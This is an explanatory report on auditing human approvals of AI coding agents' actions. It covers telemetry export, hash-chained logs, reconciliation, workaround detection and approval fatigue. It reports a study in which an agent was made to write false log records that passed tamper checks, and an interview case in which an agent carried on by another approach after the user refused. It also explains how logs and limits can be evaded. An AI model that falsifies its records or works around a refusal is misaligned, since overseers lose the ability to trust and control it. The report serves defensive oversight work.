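Whether an event identifies the user depends on how that person signs in. With a Claude account, each event includes the user's email address. With a direct API key or a model reached through another company's cloud, events include only installation and session identifiers, unless the firm adds a name. When staff ask Claude for something in a shared channel, it works under the organisation's identity, and the user fields don't show who asked. Since version 2.1.310, events from a subagent (a helper agent that the main one starts) have included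 the subagent's own identifier.

To record the settings version, Claude Code 2.1.274 and later can report a digest, a short code computed from the company's centrally managed settings. Machines with the same digest run the same company policy. Administrators have to opt in, and the digest doesn't cover a developer's personal settings.

### Which settings administrators must lock

Claude Code reads "managed settings", which the IT department distributes and users can't override. Export is only dependable if these settings fix several things:

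- **Export itself.** Managed settings should turn telemetry on and specify an exporter for each kind of record. Otherwise a setting on a developer's machine or in a repository can turn off a kind of record.
- **The destination.** Since version 2.1.217, a central destination in managed settings has removed conflicting ones that developers set. In earlier versions a more specific personal setting could override it. A debugging feature called detailed beta tracing had a similar gap until 2.1.251.
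- **The level of detail.** This includes command arguments and the settings digest, both of which are off by default.
- **A minimum version.** Claude Code will refuse to start below a version that the administrator chooses. Version 2.1.310 has every field and fix mentioned so far, apart from the safety event that Anthropic removed.

Locked settings don't guarantee that records arrive. If a firm uses a script to supply the collector's credentials and the script fails, the collector gets nothing from that session until the script works again. Anthropic's documentation warns that records from Cowork, its desktop agent, are "silently dropped" if a firm restricts network access and hasn't allowed the collector's address. A lack of records from a machine may mean that nobody used the agent or that the export failed, so administrators need to send a test prompt and confirm that its record arrives.

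### How Codex compares

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, keeps a similar record. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, export through OpenTelemetry is off by default, and Codex redacts prompts unless someone turns on prompt logging. Its events record each approval or denial, whether the decision came from configuration or the user, and each tool's result. Codex also records the approval policy and sandbox settings at the start of a session, which serve much the same purpose as Claude Code's permission mode. The representative events OpenAI lists don't include how long an approval took.

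OpenAI says Codex's result event includes a snippet of the command's output, whereas Claude Code omits output by default. The snippet can help an auditor confirm what happened, but it may also contain a password or a customer's data.

Codex seems to give administrators less control over export. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* distinguishes requirements, which users can't override, from managed defaults, which users can change during a session and Codex restores at its next start. The requirements cover approval policy, sandbox mode and several other security settings, but OpenAI's summary of them doesn't mention telemetry. PromptArmor's *Configuring Codex securely across every platform and use case* says that telemetry is one of the managed defaults. To compensate, it recommends that administrators enforce a hook, a script that runs at set points in a session. It also quotes OpenAI as saying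 that its Compliance API doesn't cover local use of Codex, so the API can't supply any missing records.

Codex ignores telemetry settings in a repository's own settings file, so that file can't turn off or redirect Codex's telemetry export. But Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Observability* (2026) reported in April that Codex produced no telemetry when run as a server that other programs call. OpenAI may have fixed this since, so a firm that runs Codex this way should check before relying on the records.

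### What a hash chain reveals

Whoever controls a log can usually edit it. A hash chain makes edits visible. A hash function turns any text into a short code of fixed length. Changing one character gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code. In the design that *aiAuthZ* (2026) sets out for logging agents' permissions, each record stores its sequence number, the previous record's hash, and its own hash:

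hash of record *n* = SHA-256(hash of record *n* − 1, *n*, contents of record *n*)

Suppose Ana's decision is record 500 of 1,000, and someone later changes its source from "config" to "user" to make it look as if she had read a prompt. A checker who recomputes the record's hash with SHA-256, a standard hash function, gets a different result from the stored hash. If the editor has replaced the stored hash too, the mismatch moves to record 501, because that record's hash was computed using record 500's old hash. To hide the edit, the editor must recompute all 501 hashes from record 500 onwards.

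An administrator with full control of the log can quickly rewrite the chain, and the rewritten chain will verify. The defence is a checkpoint, in which the system regularly sends the latest hash and the number of records to a party the administrator doesn't control. If the latest record was number 1,000, its hash after a rewrite will no longer match the copy that party holds. The count is needed too because, as *BioFirewall* (2026) points out, the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. If someone deletes the last 100 records, the other 900 still verify, and the deletion can be detected only from the count.

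Records are unprotected until the next checkpoint, so if a firm sends one checkpoint a day, someone could rewrite up to a day's records. A dishonest log operator could also show different versions of the log to different checkers. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a defence in which several independent witnesses sign each checkpoint before anyone accepts it.

### Why completeness needs a second record

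Hash chains can reveal tampering with existing records, but not actions that were never recorded. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a tamper-evident recorder for AI agents and lists completeness as a non-goal, because the recorder can't guarantee that every event reaches it.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding agent, and made the agent write false records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. All 28 logs passed the hash chain check.

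Records also go missing without any tampering. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts one command per turn. When the model sent several at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. This problem or a similar one left logs incomplete in 19 of 28 unmodified runs with one model, though each log looked complete.

Careful reading doesn't reliably reveal tampering. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 logs and asked readers whether anyone had tampered with them. One AI model flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the clean ones. Another flagged 85%, but also 42% of the clean ones. Human readers, by majority vote of three, flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the clean ones.

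A second log, kept outside the agent's software, worked much better. The researchers recorded it at the points where the software called the model and acted on its surroundings, then checked each log against the other. In runs for which they had fixed all the rules in advance, this caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean logs. The researchers made the alterations themselves, in short runs in a sandbox they controlled, and a company's second record will usually cover less than theirs did.

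Zhao reaches the same conclusion through a logical argument that compares two versions of the same month. In the first, an agent sends two emails, both with approval. In the second, it sends the same two and also a third without approval, which it doesn't log. The agent's log is identical in both versions, so any check that uses only that log must give the same result for both. The result "every email had approval" would be wrong for the second version, so no reliable check can give it from that log alone. Signatures and checkpoints don't help, because they are identical too. A mail gateway that every outgoing email must pass through would record the third email and so distinguish the two versions.

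It takes less evidence to disprove a claim than to support one. One unapproved email disproves "a person approves every email" if the approval log is complete for the period, but an auditor needs evidence covering every email to support the claim. Zhao also warns that agents often record the approvals for their own actions. In one of his invented examples, the agent's interface logged a user's confirmation, but the policy required a record from the separate server that issues approvals, and that server had none.

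The firm also needs a second record of Ana's command, the repository server's log, because Claude Code both runs the command and records her approval. If the server lists two deletions from her account and Claude Code lists one, Ana may have typed the other command herself, the export may have failed, or someone else may have used her account. Comparing the two records can reveal the discrepancy, but the firm needs further evidence to decide among these explanations.

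Every relevant action must reach the second record, and someone other than the person who controls the first must control it. If one administrator can edit both logs, the firm is again relying on one person's honesty. Sequence numbers can help reveal some missing records. *HANSARD* proposes numbering events at the point of observation, so that a missing record leaves a gap. Claude Code also numbers its events, mainly so that auditors can put them in order, and a jump from 41 to 43 would suggest a lost record. But numbering can't reveal a session that sent nothing, or a command that ran outside the tool.

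### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires logging only for high-risk systems, which include AI for hiring and credit scoring. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to keep those logs for at least six months (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026, *ComplianceAtlas*). Deployers, the organisations that use the system, must keep logs under their control for the same minimum period under Article 26, unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise.

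These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July through Regulation 2026/1744. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on its use, and a coding agent that maintains ordinary business software usually won't. Zhao notes that even where Article 12 applies, it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. A firm could meet the requirement by keeping a log that its AI system writes about itself.

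Six months is also a short time for investigating a bypass. Logs kept only that long would have been deleted well before Microsoft corrected its account of the Bing test in India.

### Storage and sensitive content

Basic records take up little space. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 developers each generate 500 agent actions a day on 250 working days a year, and that each action takes 2 kilobytes to record. The total is 250 gigabytes a year, which a large firm can easily afford to store. If each record also included 60 kilobytes of output, Claude Code's default limit for one item of content, the output would add 7.5 terabytes a year.

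Storing whole conversations takes far more space. Claude Code can save every message it sends to the model, but each message repeats the conversation so far. If each of 100 turns adds 2 kilobytes, the conversation is 200 kilobytes, but the saved messages total about 10 megabytes (2 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) kilobytes), roughly 50 times as much.

The bigger concern is that the records can contain sensitive information. A command may include a password, and a prompt may include a customer's details or a remark about a colleague. Storing both centrally creates an attractive target for thieves and lets managers read what staff write all day. Anthropic advises firms to turn on detailed tool logging only if their collector is approved to hold such content.

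An auditor can reconstruct most of an approval without the prompt, but not without the command. The prompt matters when the auditor needs to know whether Ana asked for the deletion or the agent misread her. A sensible compromise is to keep the command and the decision for years, and prompts for a shorter period under tighter access. These periods have to be set centrally, because Claude Code deletes its local transcripts after 30 days by default.

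A firm can delete sensitive text without breaking the hash chain if each record's hash covers a digest of the text rather than the text itself, as in *aiAuthZ*. After the deletion, the chain still proves that the decision happened and what it was. But a digest can reveal a short text, because anyone can hash likely guesses and look for a match. Anthropic gives this as its reason for making the settings digest optional, and many shell commands are just as short. Mixing a secret key into the digest prevents such guessing, as long as the key stays out of the log.

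## Finding actions that lack a valid approval

A firm that keeps reliable records of both actions and approvals can look for bypasses by reconciling the two. It needs a precise definition of a valid approval, because many bypasses leave some kind of approval on file. The method doesn't require statistics or a theory about why staff skip approvals.

### Reconciliation step by step

1. Take the list of completed actions from the system where they took effect, such as the repository server or the cloud platform. The approval log is the wrong place to start, because it omits every action for which nobody sought approval.
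2. Keep the actions that the firm's written rule covered on that date.
3. For each action, find every approval for the same target.
4. Test each approval. It must cover the same version, come before the action and still be in force when the action took effect. The approver must have had authority on that date and must not be the requester.
5. If one approval passes every test, match it to the action. If it covered only one action, mark it as used so that it can't match another.
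6. If no approval passes, list the action under the tests that its approvals failed.

An action needs at least one approval that passes all the tests. If Ben approved the right version too late and Chloe approved an older version in time, the action has no valid approval.

Suppose that changes to a chatbot's live prompt need approval from Ben or Chloe, and that an approval lapses after 24 hours. Here is an invented week:

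| Version that went live | Requester | Went live | Approval on record | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Ana | Mon 10:00 | Ben, version 12, Mon 09:40 | Valid |
| 13 | Ana | Mon 15:00 | Ben, version 13, Mon 16:30 | Late approval |
| 14 | Ben | Tue 11:00 | Ben, version 14, Tue 10:55 | Self-approval |
| 16 | Ana | Wed 14:00 | Chloe, version 15, Wed 13:20 | Changed after approval |
| 17 | Dev | Fri 09:00 | Chloe, version 17, Wed 17:00 | Expired approval |
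| 18 | Dev | Fri 18:00 | None | No approval |

Five of the six changes have an approval on record, but only version 12 has a valid one. Microsoft's test of Bing in India would appear on such a list as a late approval.

The list doesn't show why an action failed. Between versions 15 and 16, Ana may have corrected a spelling mistake or added an instruction that Chloe would have refused, and someone has to compare the two texts to find out. The version identifier should be a hash of the text, because Ana could reuse a version number she typed herself.

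The self-approval test compares people rather than accounts, so the firm needs a list of who owns each account. An AI agent working for Ana should count as Ana, because otherwise she could have it approve her own requests. But users of coding agents are supposed to approve their own agent's commands at permission prompts, so the test applies only where the rule requires a second person to approve.

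The firm also needs its own list of who may approve what. Outmazgin and Soffer (2014), in *A process mining-based analysis of business process work-arounds*, recommend that the manager responsible for the process write this list without consulting the software's permissions, because unauthorised people can approve things only where those permissions are too loose. In one purchasing process they studied, only one employee had authority to give financial approval, but others gave 304 of the 3,326 approvals. The researchers considered whether one of these people had been standing in for an absent colleague, but that person's approvals were spread over two years, whereas a stand-in's would cluster in a few short periods.

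Some mismatches come from poor records, so actions from any period with a gap in the approval log belong on a separate list. Approvals with no matching action are also worth checking. A single one usually means that someone dropped the work, but a large number suggests that the action log is incomplete.

### Overrides, changed settings and missing telemetry

Some systems record a bypass as it happens. GitHub lets a firm protect a branch so that every change to it needs a review. According to GitHub's audit log documentation, the event `protected_branch.policy_override` means that an administrator overrode such a requirement, and `protected_branch.destroy` means that someone removed the protection. An override is strong evidence that someone bypassed a requirement that applied, though it may have been an authorised exception.

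An administrator can merge a change without review by briefly switching off the review requirement. This isn't an override, because no requirement is in force when the merge happens. An auditor can find these merges by looking for a removal of the requirement followed soon after by its restoration, and listing everything merged in between. Reconciliation will also find them if it checks merges against the firm's written rule, but not if it checks them against the repository's settings at the time, which didn't require approval.

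Changes to an agent's permission settings are worth reviewing even before the agent acts on them. A new standing permission to run any Python command affects thousands of later commands, and an auditor who sees it on the first day can ask about it before it causes harm.

Telemetry that stops while work continues is a weaker signal. Suppose Dev's laptop usually sends 400 agent events a day, and the repository server receives about ten changes a day from his account. On Thursday the laptop sends nothing, but the server receives twelve changes. Dev may have turned off the telemetry export or used an unmonitored tool, but he may also have written the code by hand, or the export may have failed. If other laptops stopped sending events at the same minute, a failure is the most likely explanation. If the server also received no changes from Dev that day, he was probably on holiday.

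### Comparing a sequence of events with the procedure

Many procedures involve more than one approval. A model release might require safety tests, then a written report, then a board decision. Conformance checking compares the whole sequence of recorded events with a model of the procedure. *Seeing the Signs of Workarounds* (Beerepoot, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains that each event needs at least an activity, a time and a case, such as a particular release. Its classic example is the "four-eyes principle", under which a second person must check the work. The comparison can also cover who performed each step, how long it took and which data changed.

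Outmazgin and Soffer's rule for skipped steps flags a case when a step appears in the record but none of the steps that should come immediately before it appears anywhere earlier. Suppose a release needs both safety tests and a legal review. The rule flags a record that goes straight from draft to release, but not one that contains the legal review and no safety tests, because one of the two required steps is there. Outmazgin and Soffer acknowledge that the rule may be too coarse to catch every bypass. Where a procedure requires several checks, the firm has to look for each one separately.

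Outmazgin and Soffer began with 25 interviews, in which employees described six types of workaround. Logs could reveal four of these, and the researchers searched for them in two years of purchasing records from three organisations:

| Process | Cases | Skipped a step | Changed data after the decision | Acted without authority | Recorded work afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic organisation, purchase approval | 3,688 | 5.1% | 1.3% | 2.7% | 5.9% |
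| Equipment manufacturer, purchase approval | 6,920 | 53.2% | 8.8% | 22.3% | 12.0% |
| Equipment manufacturer, ordering | 4,211 | 6.8% | 7.2% | 24.4% | 12.6% |
| Medical equipment seller, purchase approval | 21,289 | 75.3% | 25.0% | 3.5% | 68.1% |
| Medical equipment seller, ordering | 5,217 | 11.9% | 4.8% | 9.0% | 4.1% |

Changing data after the decision is the same problem as Ana's version 16. In one process, staff reopened 660 closed purchase requests and closed 485 of them again without a new approval. The test for work recorded afterwards is a long delay followed by steps that finish implausibly fast. In one example, a director took 15 days to approve a purchase, and the two remaining steps then took less than a minute each. The researchers infer that staff had gone ahead before the approval and filled in the record later.

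The percentages count cases that fit a pattern, not confirmed workarounds, and some of the percentages are doubtful. For example, the 304 unauthorised financial approvals seem to come from the academic organisation. They would be about 8% of its cases, but the table gives 2.7% for all unauthorised actions there.

Across 20 steps in the five processes, staff skipped slower steps more often (a correlation of 0.61) and skipped a step less often when it belonged to a different department from the steps around it (−0.50). The figures are rough, the sample is small, and steps in the same process influence one another, but the results support the view that delay encourages bypass. They also suggest that a reviewer from another team is harder to skip.

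Conformance checking depends on an accurate model of the official procedure. The case study *Using process mining for workarounds analysis in context* (2023) found that incomplete models hindered detection. *Forging the LongSWORD* (Löhr, Bartelheimer and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 50.8% of 41,526 orders at a German maker of pressure-relief equipment followed the standard process. A strict check against that process would flag more than 20,000 orders, many for ordinary reasons such as remaking a faulty part.

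A real deviation may also be an improvement. Beerepoot and colleagues found that hospital staff were screening patients for malnutrition before formal admission, although the rules called for screening afterwards. One patient arrived at 15:39, was screened at 15:48 and was admitted at 18:24. The researchers saw no obvious drawbacks and suggested that the hospital might adopt the practice.

The researchers found this workaround and seven others in the hospital's logs. They had chosen the eight, from 51 identified through interviews and observation at five other healthcare organisations, because the data could show them. Finding these eight therefore doesn't mean that logs would have revealed the other 43.

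### Looking for unusual cases

Pattern-based detection doesn't need a model of the procedure, because it looks for cases that differ from the rest. Researchers at Utrecht University developed one such method, SWORD (Semi-automated WORkaround Detection). *The SWORD is Mightier than the Interview*, by Van der Waal, Beerepoot and colleagues, lists its 22 patterns, of which 16 came from earlier research and six from 81 workarounds in healthcare. Eight patterns concern which activities occur and in what order, three the data, five who did the work, and six timing.

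Thirteen of the patterns can reveal new workarounds without any knowledge of the procedure. The other nine need specific knowledge, for example that an emergency patient must have two pain scores before discharge.

Several patterns have counterparts in AI approvals. One person may appear at every step of a release that should involve two people. A requester may resubmit the same change until somebody accepts it. Staff may write "urgent, agreed by phone" in a comment box instead of completing the approval field.

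For most patterns, SWORD measures how unusual a case is with a z-score:

*z* = (value for this case − average) / standard deviation

In the emergency room that the Utrecht team studied, a physician saw patients 36 minutes after arrival on average, with a standard deviation of 101 minutes. In the most unusual cases, the recorded wait averaged 71 hours, a z-score of about 42. The software ranks the cases, and someone who knows the work then judges whether the top-ranked ones show a workaround, a mistake or a patient with unusual needs.

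The main test took place in the emergency room and a nursing ward for patients with cerebrovascular disease at the University Medical Center Utrecht. The data covered 341 emergency cases and 31 ward cases from one week. Nine of the thirteen patterns suited the available data. The researchers interviewed one physician from each department for an hour and a half, whereas earlier studies that relied on interviews and observation had needed 20 to 30 hours of experts' time.

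The physicians confirmed seven types of workaround in the emergency room and four on the ward, all of which *SWORD Extractor* (van der Waal, van de Weerd and Reijers, 2024) describes as previously undiscovered. In one, staff recorded new patients as emergency room admissions even though they never went there, because other departments had difficulty registering new patients at weekends and an admission gave them a patient number. In another, busy nurses sent patients home before completing the checks that the software required for discharge, then listed them as being elsewhere in the hospital until someone could fill in the checks.

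The study counts types of workaround, not how many flagged cases were real. For most patterns, the emergency physician saw summary figures for the top 30 cases and the full record of only the highest-ranked one. Recognising a workaround in a summary confirms that the type exists, but not that all 30 cases involved it. An auditor therefore can't use the study to estimate what share of flags would be worth pursuing.

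A later study by the same group comes closer. *Whetting the SWORD* (2024) combined the patterns into one model and had an expert label a few cases at a time. After 10 to 15 labelled cases, the model reached an F1 score of about 0.75. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged cases that are real, with sensitivity, the share of real cases that the model flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

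A model that scores 0.75 could have 75% precision and find 75% of workarounds, or have 60% precision and find all of them. The second model would give an auditor many more false alarms for each real case.

### A neural network trained on artificial workarounds

A neural network can learn combinations of signs that no one has written down, but it needs labelled examples, and real logs have no labels showing which cases contain workarounds. Weinzierl and colleagues, in *Detecting temporal workarounds in business processes* (2021), made their own examples from four public logs. They removed unusual cases from the training data, replaced them with copies of normal ones, and inserted seven types of artificial workaround, including skipped, repeated and swapped steps, into 30% of the cases.

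The network's F1 score across all types ranged from 0.823 on travel permits at a Dutch university to 0.440 on applications to a financial institution. It worked better on structured processes whose cases resembled one another.

On the travel permits, the network flagged 362 of 381 artificial workarounds and wrongly flagged 47 of about 890 other cases, so 89% of its flags were correct. (The paper's discussion gives 379 correct flags, but only 362 fits the size of the test set.) The network can therefore detect the kinds of change the researchers inserted, but real staff may deviate in other ways.

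The researchers also ran the network on about 700 travel permits that they had not altered, and it flagged 195. They offered possible explanations for a few of these. In one case, an employee had travelled without a supervisor's approval. The researchers suggested that the employee might have been a supervisor who could approve their own trips, which would make the flag a false alarm.

Outmazgin and Soffer's fixed rules are easier to defend than a network's output, because an auditor can show an employee which step is missing. SWORD's rankings fall between the two, because an auditor can explain why a case is unusual, but being unusual is not in itself a violation.

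### Splitting requests to stay under a limit

Employees can sometimes avoid an approval by splitting one large request into several small ones. Outmazgin and Soffer couldn't define a general pattern to detect this, though they heard of it in their interviews, usually from experienced staff who knew the rules. Each request on its own complies with the procedure, so an auditor has to look at many requests together.

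Suppose that AI subscriptions costing more than $5,000 a year need a security review, and that a firm counts last year's requests by price:

| Price | Requests |
|---|---|
| $3,501–$4,000 | 52 |
| $4,001–$4,500 | 47 |
| $4,501–$5,000 | 96 |
| $5,001–$5,500 | 21 |
| $5,501–$6,000 | 36 |

Without the limit, the number of requests would probably fall steadily, with about 43 in the band just below it. The actual number is 53 higher. Chance alone would typically move a count of 43 by six or seven, so something about the limit is affecting what people request.

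The excess just below the limit may not come from splitting. Sellers may charge $4,999 because they know many customers have a $5,000 limit, and a team may honestly buy fewer licences to avoid the review. A team that trims its order moves one request from just above the limit to just below it. Only about 18 requests are missing from the band just above the limit, so trimming orders from that band can't explain all of the excess. Splitting could explain more, because splitting one $9,500 purchase adds two requests below the limit.

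To find individual split purchases, the auditor can add up each team's requests to the same supplier within, say, 30 days. Two requests for $4,800 and $4,700 in one week would stand out as a $9,500 purchase. The auditor could also find a $12,000 purchase split into three $4,000 requests, which would not add to the excess of requests just below the limit.

Limits on AI agents have the same weakness. If an agent needs approval to delete more than 100 records with one command, it can delete 900 without approval by using ten commands of 90 each. It might do this only because it works in batches, not to avoid the control. A daily limit on total deletions would stop the splitting whether or not it was deliberate.

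### Why most statistical flags are false alarms

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when bypass is rare. Suppose 100,000 of a firm's actions needed approval, and staff or agents bypassed it in 0.5% of them. A detector that flags 90% of bypasses and wrongly flags 2% of proper actions would flag 450 bypasses and 1,990 proper actions.

| | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Bypasses | 500 | 450 |
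| Proper actions | 99,500 | 1,990 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,440 |

Only 450 of the 2,440 flags, or 18%, mark real violations. Checking them all at ten minutes each would take one person about ten weeks. If managers treated every flag as a violation, they would accuse people wrongly more than four times out of five.

Catching more bypasses would barely increase the share of alerts that are correct. Even if the detector caught all 500, only 20% of its alerts would be real bypasses. Cutting the false-positive rate from 2% to 0.2% would instead raise that share to 69%, because there would be only 199 false alarms.

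The same problem affects Weinzierl and colleagues' result. On the travel permits, their network caught 95% of the workarounds and wrongly flagged about 5.3% of other cases. Its flags were right 89% of the time because the researchers had put workarounds into 30% of cases. If only 0.5% of actions were bypasses, the same network would flag about 475 bypasses and 5,250 proper actions per 100,000 actions, and only 8% of its flags would be right.

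A firm can get a rough estimate of its own hit rate by checking a random sample of 100 flags. It's much harder to estimate how many bypasses the detector misses. If the firm checks 300 randomly chosen unflagged actions and finds no bypass, the true rate among unflagged actions could still be as high as about 1%, twice the rate assumed for all actions in the example.

Exact matching should therefore come first. Suppose 400 of the 500 bypasses have a missing or invalid approval, and the other 100 have a valid-looking approval that nobody reviewed. If the records are complete, exact matching finds all 400 with no false alarms and gives a reason for each. If the firm runs the detector first and matches only the actions it flags, it misses about 40 of the 400 for no benefit.

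After reconciliation, only 100 bypasses remain among 99,600 actions. The detector flags 90 of them and the same 1,990 proper actions, so about 4% of its flags are correct. A firm can use these flags to decide which approvals to examine first, but not as evidence against anyone.

Reconciliation also has a base-rate problem if records go missing. If the firm loses 1% of its valid approvals, 995 proper actions will appear to have none, more than twice the 400 actions that really lack a valid approval. These false alarms are easier to clear up than statistical ones because lost records often come from one server or one hour. Before questioning anyone, an auditor should sort the flagged actions by time and source and look for such clusters.

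### From hospital wards to AI approvals

None of these detection studies examined approvals of AI actions. The reasoning behind reconciliation and conformance checking applies to any process with good records, but pattern-based detection's success in a hospital is weaker evidence that it would work on AI approvals.

SWORD has had some success outside hospitals. According to van der Waal and colleagues, it revealed two types of workaround in a university's finance work without using any knowledge of the procedure. Results in industry were poorer. At the German maker of pressure-relief equipment, Löhr and colleagues found that seven patterns led to verified workarounds and eight to false alarms. At a fuel company, one pattern led to a workaround and five to false alarms. Across both companies, 13 of the 21 patterns that flagged something led to false alarms. These figures count patterns rather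 than cases, so they don't give a false-alarm rate for individual flags.

Many of the hospital findings also depended on people entering data by hand. Nurses took measurements on time but typed them in later, and this delay showed up in the timing patterns. A coding agent's software records the time of each command automatically, so such delays will be rare in its logs. They could still appear where people record approvals by hand, as in the minutes of a release board.

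Prompt changes and model releases follow a few fixed steps, so unusual cases should stand out. But two sessions with a coding agent may have almost nothing in common, and an unusual sequence of commands may only mean an unusual task. Coding agents also produce far more actions to review. A physician could judge the top 30 cases from a week with 341 patients, but 1,000 developers whose agents each take 500 actions a day would produce half a million actions daily.

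A bypass that most people practise doesn't look unusual. Almost half of Claude Code's active command-line users have a standing permission for shell commands, so a search for unusual behaviour might flag the developers who still read every prompt. Löhr and colleagues noticed the same problem in factories, where a workaround can replace the official procedure so completely that no single case stands out. They suggest watching for drift in overall measures of the process. For example, a chart would show the average wait for an approval falling from 40 seconds to five over a year, even if no individual approval looked odd.

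## Bypass that the approval log does not show

Reconciliation misses careless approvals and work done in tools that the firm doesn't monitor. An auditor has to measure approvers' attention to find the careless approvals and look outside the approval system to find the unmonitored work.

### An experiment with a planted command

The best measurement of approval without review comes from an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. They worked in a test environment and answered permission prompts as they came up. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because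 only the displayed text had changed.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Auto mode's second model blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the rest of this table follows by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
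| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers refused the dangerous command about 17% of the time when they saw it early in a session, but about 5% when they had already answered 50 or more prompts. The later rate is not much higher than the 3% refusal rate for all permission prompts in ordinary use. The comparison is rough because testers and ordinary users are different groups, but it suggests that few testers were distinguishing a dangerous command from a routine one late in a session.

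Anthropic designed the test and sells the automated check that did so well in it. The company doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless prompts, so some of the 143 may have refused by luck. The planted commands were also easy cases. In Anthropic's earlier test on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, auto mode missed 17%.

The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose if a command wiped the test environment, so they may have been less careful than a developer whose own work is at risk. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. It isn't clear which effect was larger.

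The fall from 17% to 5% is also less certain than it looks. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people rather than the same people at different times. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when to show that command. People who click quickly get through more prompts, so those who reached 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start. Fatigue is still the most likely explanation for most of the fall.

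The 13.6% catch rate is therefore a poor estimate for any particular firm. But even if developers at work caught dangerous commands three times as often as the testers did, they would still approve nearly 60% of them.

### Independent evidence of fatigue

Researchers with no product to sell have found similar habits, though they haven't repeated the experiment. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 64% said they "often" or "very often" approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The share for each kind ranged from 21% for letting the agent read passwords or other sensitive files to 36% for letting it use the internet or outside tools, so developers do seem to pay more attention to riskier requests.

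Among developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code, 61% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. Chance could easily explain this difference, so a firm can't assume that careful code reviewers also read permission prompts.

Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how long and how often people had used agents. This is a reason to doubt that warnings alone would make people review actions more closely, though it doesn't show that awareness makes them careless.

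The survey relies on self-reports, and its sample, recruited through social media, referrals and a paid panel, doesn't represent developers in general. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) avoids self-reports by using records of 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents on public GitHub projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half, and the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% from reviewers' earliest reviews to their latest. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything.

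Yu and colleagues think reviewers had become used to the agents' work and were inspecting it less, but they concede that the agents' code may have improved. The fall in comments fits either explanation, because a reviewer who finds fewer faults will also comment less and approve more. Even among the later reviews, only about a third ended in approval, so people were still scrutinising pull requests far more than they scrutinise permission prompts.

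Some approvers read the prompt but can't tell what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about AI agents and users' files, and attributed 31 of them partly to prompts that showed a command but not its effect on files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains, so even an attentive approver would have to open the script to know what it does. A low catch rate can therefore come from uninformative prompts as well as from tired approvers.

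### What approval rates and decision times show

The approval rate is the simplest measure of review, but it means little unless the auditor knows how many requests the reviewer should have refused. If only one permission prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them and look more careless than the average Claude Code user, who approves 97%. A reviewer can also look more careful by refusing a few harmless requests at random.

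A high approval rate isn't evidence of trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that people may approve repeatedly out of habit, fatigue or a need to get on with their work. A tool that infers what the user wants from past approvals could therefore grant standing permission for actions the user approved carelessly.

Comparing refusals across types of request is more informative. Users rejected 39% of Claude's plans, which shows that people using the same product do push back. But they may reject a plan because they'd prefer a different design, whereas a permission prompt is mostly about safety. Within permission prompts, an approver who refuses deletions on a live server no more often than code formatting may not be reading either kind of request, or the agent may be proposing only sensible deletions.

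A refusal doesn't always stop the action. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, one interviewee refused several requests, and the agent carried on with another approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the agent was still respecting the limit they had tried to set.

Decision time sometimes shows that nobody read a request. A 600-word plan takes two and a half minutes to read at about 240 words a minute, a typical adult speed. Someone who approves it after eight seconds can't have read it, unless they read it while the agent was writing it. But a one-line command takes only two or three seconds to read, so a quick approval doesn't show whether the person read it. Ana's nine seconds were enough to read her command, though probably not to check whether a colleague still needed the branch.

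Long decision times are even less useful. In Yu and colleagues' study, the median time from the opening of a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, while comments fell. The pull requests probably spent the extra time in a queue, but a manager could have mistaken the delay for more careful review. Staff who know the firm times them can also wait before clicking.

### A seeded test

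A seeded test measures review more directly, and many firms already use the same idea when they send staff fake scam emails. If a firm plants 50 harmless but dangerous-looking requests among its developers' permission prompts and the developers refuse 10, the catch rate is 20%.

With only 50 tests, the true rate could be noticeably higher or lower. Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval for a proportion:

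(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

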